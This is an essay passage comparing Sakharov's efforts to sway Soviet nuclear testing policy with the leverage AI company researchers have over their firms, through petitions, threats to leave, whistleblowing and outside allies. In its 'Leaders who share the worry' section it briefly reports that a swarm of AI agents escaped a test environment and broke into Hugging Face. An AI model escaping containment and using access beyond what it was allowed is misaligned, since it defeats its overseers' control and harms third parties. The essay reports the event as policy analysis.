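In 1974 Sakharov claimed only that "it is possible that my initiative was of help". He later wrote in his *Memoirs* that he was proud of his contribution. Other accounts give him much more credit. According to *Responsibility of the Scientist*, the breakthrough became possible only after he convinced Khrushchev. The American Institute of Physics also credits him with persuading the Soviet leadership, but notes that the proposal was American.

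Sakharov's own version fits the evidence better, because Khrushchev had several other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in October 1962, and even the online biography describes it as a turning point in how politicians thought about nuclear danger. The treaty also followed five years of diplomacy, and *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2019) traces it to the negotiations that began when Eisenhower joined the 1958 moratorium.

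By 1963 the treaty would also restrict the Soviet weapons programme much less than it would have a few years before. Khrushchev told Harriman that there had already been enough tests and that the nuclear powers could go on building weapons without more testing. His engineers were preparing to test underground in any case. They had begun digging tunnels at Novaya Zemlya in May 1960 and carried out an underground test in Kazakhstan in October 1961. They then stopped digging to finish the atmospheric series and started again in August 1963, as Khalturin and colleagues recount.

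Given all this, Khrushchev could well have accepted the Western offer without hearing from Sakharov. It may still have helped that the idea also came from his own bomb designers, who could vouch that the programme would survive it. A stronger claim would need evidence that Adamsky's memorandum or Sakharov's talk with Slavsky changed Khrushchev's mind, and the accounts that give Sakharov the decisive role offer none.

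Even a small part in bringing about this treaty could have mattered a great deal. Sakharov thought the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions. The 1961 and 1962 tests at Novaya Zemlya totaled about 219 megatons, which at his rate meant some 2.2 million victims. His estimate therefore holds if testing would otherwise have continued at that pace for two more years and if very small doses do harm.

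Sakharov took both the duplicate test and the treaty to the same minister, Slavsky. In September 1962 he asked Slavsky to give up a test that the ministry wanted, for the sake of victims whom Slavsky did not believe in or did not count. The treaty let the ministry keep testing underground and gave Khrushchev an agreement without inspectors. It also did not depend, as stopping the test did, on a telephone call getting through before a bomber reached its target.

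### Staying on, and removal in 1968

The treaty gave Sakharov a reason to keep his post, because a similar chance to be useful might come again. But from the autumn of 1963 he also worked seriously on pure science.

Sakharov had one clear success soon afterwards, but it owed little to his place in the weapons programme. In June 1964 he spoke at the Academy of Sciences against admitting Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of Trofim Lysenko, who had destroyed Soviet genetics with Stalin's backing. The Academy voted Nuzhdin down. Sakharov had a vote in this decision, and he was speaking to other voters who could reject the candidate themselves.

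His influence with the political leadership shrank after Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev that October. In February 1967 he wrote to Brezhnev on behalf of four arrested dissidents. Slavsky then told a meeting of physicists that Sakharov was a good scientist but muddleheaded as a politician. The authorities took away one of his positions and halved his salary, according to sakharov.space's *Chapter 4. The Turning Point*, though he remained the Installation's deputy scientific director. He could still telephone Brezhnev, and did so that year about the pollution of Lake Baikal. Brezhnev avoided the subject, and they never spoke again.

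In July 1967 Sakharov tried once more to influence weapons policy from inside. The United States had proposed a moratorium on defences against ballistic missiles. In a secret nine-page letter to the government, with two technical appendices, he used his expertise to argue that accepting would serve Soviet interests, because a race to build such defences would make nuclear war more likely. He also asked to publish an accompanying article in a Soviet newspaper to help American scientists restrain their own hawks, but the authorities refused. The two countries did agree to limit missile defences in 1972, but by then Sakharov had been out of the programme for nearly four years.

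Early in 1968 Sakharov began an essay for a much wider audience, *Thoughts on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*. In it he warned of nuclear war, called for free debate and argued that the capitalist and socialist systems should gradually converge. He let it circulate in samizdat, uncensored copies that readers typed and passed on, and also sent it to Brezhnev. In June the head of the KGB had Khariton ask Sakharov to withdraw it. In an extract from his Memoirs, Time's *Sakharov*, Sakharov recalls that Khariton read the essay on a train journey with him and told him it was awful, meaning the content, not the style. Sakharov answered that it expressed his beliefs and that it was too late to withdraw it.

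A Dutch newspaper published the essay on 6 July. Sakharov heard the news on foreign radio on 10 July, seven years to the day after his clash with Khrushchev. The next morning he told Khariton about it and flew to Moscow, and he never entered his office again. Slavsky asked him to declare that the foreign publication was unauthorised and did not reflect his views, but Sakharov refused.

Slavsky had put up with private objections for ten years, but he acted on this public one within weeks. In August Khariton told Sakharov that Slavsky did not want him back at the Installation and that he was to stay in Moscow for the time being. Sakharov said in Time that he took this as a dismissal. In 1969 he moved to the Academy's Physics Institute, at lower pay and rank. By the end of that year, publishers around the world had printed more than 18 million copies of the essay.

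## How far the comparison with AI company researchers holds

Some employees of AI companies already compare their work to the early nuclear age. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, to ask for ways to slow AI development. In a comment attached to the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that creates better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom.

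Authors who make the comparison at length draw very different lessons from it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that treaties reduced the nuclear danger, and that AI researchers should now take a leading part in working out how to limit military AI. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, is more suspicious of insiders. Matias discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about Cold War experts who advised the government and campaigned for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, for example, became known for an article against a weapon that their first draft had supported, and had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Matias thinks people should ask how AI insiders got their positions and who benefits from their warnings. Sakharov does not fit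 this view easily, because the state had rewarded him lavishly and he still released the essay that led to his removal from his post.

*Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) describes other scientists who tried to change nuclear weapons policy, some of them successfully. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works on the lessons of nuclear history for governing AI, a different question from what a dissenting employee can achieve.

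The comparison with Sakharov below is new and not taken from these authors. It concerns insider leverage, the ability of someone working inside a programme to change its leaders' decisions. Sakharov's case suggests that this leverage depends on how much losing the insider would harm the programme, and on whether the insider has access to the decision-maker, learns of plans in time to act, and has allies outside.

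### Leaders who share the worry

Sakharov could hand a note to Khrushchev, the head of the government, who told him in reply to leave politics to others. By contrast, researchers at the leading AI companies often work for people who say they have the same concerns. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

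On the first day 1,134 people signed, almost a quarter of them (267) anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. They withheld their names even though some of their companies' most senior people had given theirs. The total later reached 1,386. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

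The employees' statement is weak evidence that insiders have influence, because employees who agree with their chief executive have not changed anyone's decision. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei linked to the employees' statement but did not list it as a reason.

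In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

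The order of events does not show that the July statement caused the delay. Amodei had signed the statement himself, and the worries he described in September could explain the delay on their own.

The delay may also gain very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled its effect and estimated that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research.

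Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. According to the group's model, if the company kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

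Sakharov wanted to stop one explosion, and everyone involved could see that he had failed. It is harder to tell whether a company has slowed down. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. Employees might therefore help enforce a promise even if they had no part in making it.

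A sympathetic chief executive also controls less than Khrushchev did. Khrushchev could stop every Soviet test with one order, as he did in 1958. Amodei can slow only Anthropic, so an employee who persuaded him would still have to persuade most of the industry. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

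Khrushchev used the same kind of argument when he told Nehru that American testing left him no choice. Competition with the United States does not explain the duplicate test nearly as well, since Sakharov asked only that one of two similar explosions be cancelled. AI researchers may likewise have a better chance of influencing decisions that do not affect their company's position in the race.

Critics can also accuse Anthropic of the inconsistency that weakened Sakharov's protests. He objected to the tests of 1961 and then helped build the largest bomb in the series. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and pushing its rivals to race as well. Anthropic's defence is that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices. If so, staff who stay have some chance of improving the whole industry,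 but they also help speed it up.

### Threats to leave

Slavsky could dismiss Sakharov's threat to resign partly because Sakharov made it alone. The only other place a Soviet bomb designer could do such work was a second laboratory under the same minister. An AI researcher can join a rival company, and large groups of employees can threaten to leave together.

Google's staff used collective action to win an early concession of a kind that Sakharov never won on testing. In 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

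But the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and Google's promise lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed it from its published AI principles, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. The protest changed what one company did for a while, but the military still wanted the technology and other firms still supplied it.

OpenAI's staff made a much stronger threat in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within a week. Unlike Sakharov, the staff had somewhere else to go and would have wrecked their organization by leaving.

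They used this power to restore a chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him, not to restrain anyone. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. A mass threat to leave depends on most of the staff supporting the cause, and Sakharov lacked that support because most of his colleagues thought the tests were practically safe. A safety researcher who disagrees with most of the company is in a similar position.

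Military contracts divided AI employees again in 2026. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI insider writes that the contract rules out domestic mass surveillance and directing lethal autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the letter influenced those terms.

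Researchers can also influence companies less publicly, through recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He is describing his own strategy as chief executive, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may mention a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much the practice matters to them. Even if recruitment works as Amodei describes, it is better suited to spreading a general practice than to stopping a particular decision.

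All these forms of leverage depend on companies needing their researchers, and AI may reduce that need. Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to help build the next generation of models across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

If they are right, losing a researcher may soon do a company less harm, just as the Installation's other theorists made Sakharov easier to replace. But AI can take on more of the work without making the remaining people easier to replace. They could even become harder to replace for a time, because a company may depend more on someone who directs many AI agents well than it did on someone who wrote code alone. If AI eventually takes over the directing too, even a threat like the one at OpenAI in 2023 would put little pressure on a company.

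### Time to act and freedom to speak

Sakharov knew about the duplicate test weeks in advance, but the ministry moved it to an earlier hour, and his last appeal came too late. AI development usually leaves more room to reverse a decision, because a training run lasts far longer than an explosion and a company can stop it partway. OpenAI paused its model training after the July incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

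The time available to act may be shrinking. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that at the current pace new models would significantly increase the consequences of misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks. Some events are also hard to reverse, such as the release or theft of a model's weights. A company can use a new model for its own research before the public hears of it, so even a 14-day wait could matter.

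Early knowledge is of limited use to employees who are not allowed to share it. The Soviet state kept Sakharov's work secret and controlled the press. AI researchers in democratic countries can talk to journalists and publish their views, and some openly criticise their employers while staying in their jobs. The OpenAI insider on Windows on Theory wrote that, if someone had to work on weapons or spying, they would prefer it not to be OpenAI. But researchers sign confidentiality agreements, and companies have commercial and security reasons to enforce them.

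OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public in October 2026, shows how disputed that boundary can be. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had breached its trust by violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not say exactly what they had done. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

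The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the three wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without details of the alleged violations. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, as the researchers fear.

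Whistleblower law gives AI company researchers more protection than Sakharov had, but it has gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

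The act does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. It protects reports of particular dangers and violations, so an employee who merely thinks the company is moving too fast may get little help from it. Sakharov's objection to the duplicate test was similar to that employee's, since the test broke no Soviet rule.

### Allies outside the company

While Sakharov worked on weapons, he had almost no one outside the programme to turn to, and Slavsky removed him within weeks of his essay's publication abroad. Dissenting AI researchers can get support from elected politicians. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that, after the OpenAI dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed. In a letter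 that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety urged AI companies to work together to slow development.

The companies could refuse these requests, but governments can also compel companies to act. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Persuading officials with that power might achieve more than persuading a chief executive. But a government that sees AI as a contest with a foreign rival may want its companies to go faster, just as Khrushchev wanted more tests when he thought the Americans were ahead.

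An agreement between rival states would ease that pressure, but it would be harder to verify than the treaty Sakharov supported in 1963, which needed no inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz describe a later nuclear agreement under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They write that AI has no comparable measurement that experts everywhere would accept.

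Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier AI company, a role similar to that of the inspectors Khrushchev refused to admit. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. If a company allows it, its worried researchers could talk to evaluators whose careers do not depend on the company. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI suggests that a law requiring evaluators would also need to protect employees who speak to them.
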